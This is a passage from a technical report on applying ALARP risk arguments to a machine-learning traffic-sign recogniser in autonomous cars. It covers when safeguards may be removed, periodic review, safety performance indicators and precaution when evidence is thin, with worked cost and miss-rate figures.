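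Removing a safeguard can be justified if the original reason for it has gone. On one unmanned platform in the guidance, the wells were producing more water and less gas, and the operator had taken some equipment out of use. The deluge system, which sprays water on fires, still covered the same areas and took a lot of effort to maintain. Engineers used experimental results and examined every production scenario, including start-up. They concluded that some areas no longer contained enough flammable material to need the system. Oil & Gas UK did not count this as reverse ALARP because the hazard had changed. The withdrawn HSE note likewise treated relaxing controls as exceptional, and gave the example of a substance that turns out to be much less toxic than people had thought.

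A better recogniser does not change the hazard in this way. Even if retraining halves the number of missed signs, the car can still miss one and enter a junction without stopping, so the company has no similar reason to remove the radar.

The rule is harder to defend for a safeguard that never worked. If a monitor was meant to catch doubtful outputs but caught none of the recogniser's errors in a large trial, keeping it protects nobody. The company should justify removing it with the evidence that it is ineffective, not the cost of running it. If companies had to keep ineffective safeguards forever, they might avoid trying new ones.

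Refusing to upgrade a system because it is near the end of its life is different from removing a safeguard. ONR may accept a short remaining life as a reason not to upgrade if the end date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away, and if the risk is below the unacceptable region and the company keeps reviewing it.

### What reopens the decision

The duty to reduce risk continues after release. ONR expects companies to review their risk assessments periodically and whenever circumstances change.

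Retraining reopens the target claim, because the old test result applies only to the old version, but it need not reopen every part of the ALARP argument. When a company builds another reactor to the same design, ONR may let it reuse the earlier argument if the overall risk is low and the company accounts for operating experience and differences between sites. By analogy, new cars with an unchanged recogniser could rely on the existing record if they drive on the same kinds of street. A retrained recogniser is not a copy of the old one, but the old record still gives a useful list of measures and costs.

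A new operating scope, such as streets in Austria, requires new test data. The environment can also change within the same scope. Bloomfield and colleagues mention new kinds of object, more autonomous vehicles on the road and people who behave differently around them.

An incident can be consistent with the record. At a miss rate of 0.05%, the fleet is expected to miss about five signs a day. The team should reopen the decision if misses become more frequent, if they do more harm than the team assumed, or if an incident reveals a cause that the record left out. A crash at a sign with stickers on it would be evidence supporting the engineer's doubt.

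The team may have to adopt a measure it rejected earlier if the technology gets cheaper. It can prepare by recording the price at which it would reconsider each measure. After the map check, the voting networks would prevent about £11,000 of harm over three years, so with a factor of 10 the company would have to fit them if they cost less than £110,000. With two years left, the limit would be about £73,000. New cars will be in use for longer, so the company might have to fit the networks in new cars but not in old ones.

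### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement taken during operation that shows whether a claim or assumption in the assurance case still holds. The team sets a threshold for each indicator and decides in advance what to do if the measurement crosses it.

In the specimen, the team assumes that at most 0.01% of signs lie outside the operating scope. The fleet passes about 300,000 signs a month, so it should pass at most 30 of these a month on average. The test result still supports the target if the share is as high as about 0.016%, or 49 signs a month. If the team sets its alarm at 42 signs a month, a fleet averaging 30 would trigger it by chance about once every four years, while a fleet averaging 49 would trigger it in most months.

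Missed signs are harder to count because the recogniser produces no record of a sign it fails to detect. The car can compare the recogniser's output with the map, but a temporary stop sign at roadworks may be missing from both. The team therefore needs another way to find missed signs, such as having people review a random sample of recordings.

Fraunhofer IKS offers to help companies set up such indicators, along with rules for revising the safety argument when the model or data change. Its description of these services includes no case in which an indicator led a developer to resume work on a learned component.

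Oil & Gas UK describes a similar practice for pressure safety valves, which protect equipment from bursting. An offshore platform has hundreds of these valves, and their failure rates differ by a factor of almost 100 depending on the fluid they handle. Engineers calculated a maximum maintenance interval for each valve, then checked its operating history. If a valve had performed poorly, they shortened the interval, so its record led directly to more safety work. If it had no history, they did not lengthen the interval. The guidance does not call these records safety performance indicators, and a valve is much simpler to assess than a neural network.

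### When too little is known about which measures work

Fraunhofer IESE researchers, who developed the two-claim assurance case, admit that engineers know too little about which measures work, alone or in combination. This gap affects nearly every line of the specimen's table of measures. If nobody knows whether voting networks prevent 20% or 60% of misses, the ratio of 45 could really be 15.

They reply that data from operation and market monitoring would, over time, build up knowledge that safety standards could adopt. They cite safety performance indicators as an existing approach but say it needs to be adapted to arguments about AI.

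The reply is convincing for a large fleet. Suppose half the cars receive a version trained on corrected labels and the other half keep the old one. In a month, each half passes 150,000 signs. If the new labels halve the misses, the new version will miss about 38 signs and the old one about 75, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. The company should assign the cars at random, so that the groups do not differ in their routes or weather.

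It does little for the first deployment, because these data do not exist before release. The team can compare versions on its analysis data, but cannot yet confirm that the improvements also occur on the street. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a novel system might start with limited operation to build confidence, if the higher risk during that period is acceptable. In a 90-day trial, 20 supervised cars would pass 18,000 signs. The trial could reveal a serious mistake in the test data or operating scope. But if two versions each had a trial of this size, one would be expected to miss nine signs and the other four or five, which is too small a difference to show which was better.

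The first company to deploy a component therefore has to act without this knowledge. Oil & Gas UK recommends a precautionary approach where technology is new and the evidence is inconclusive. Under this approach, the company replaces uncertain estimates with conservative ones and may have to adopt a measure whose cost appears grossly disproportionate. In the specimen, the case against the voting networks depends on two figures, the £20 of harm per missed sign and the 20% reduction in misses. If the team cannot show that these are cautious, it may have to spend the £1 million or restrict where the cars drive until it has better evidence.
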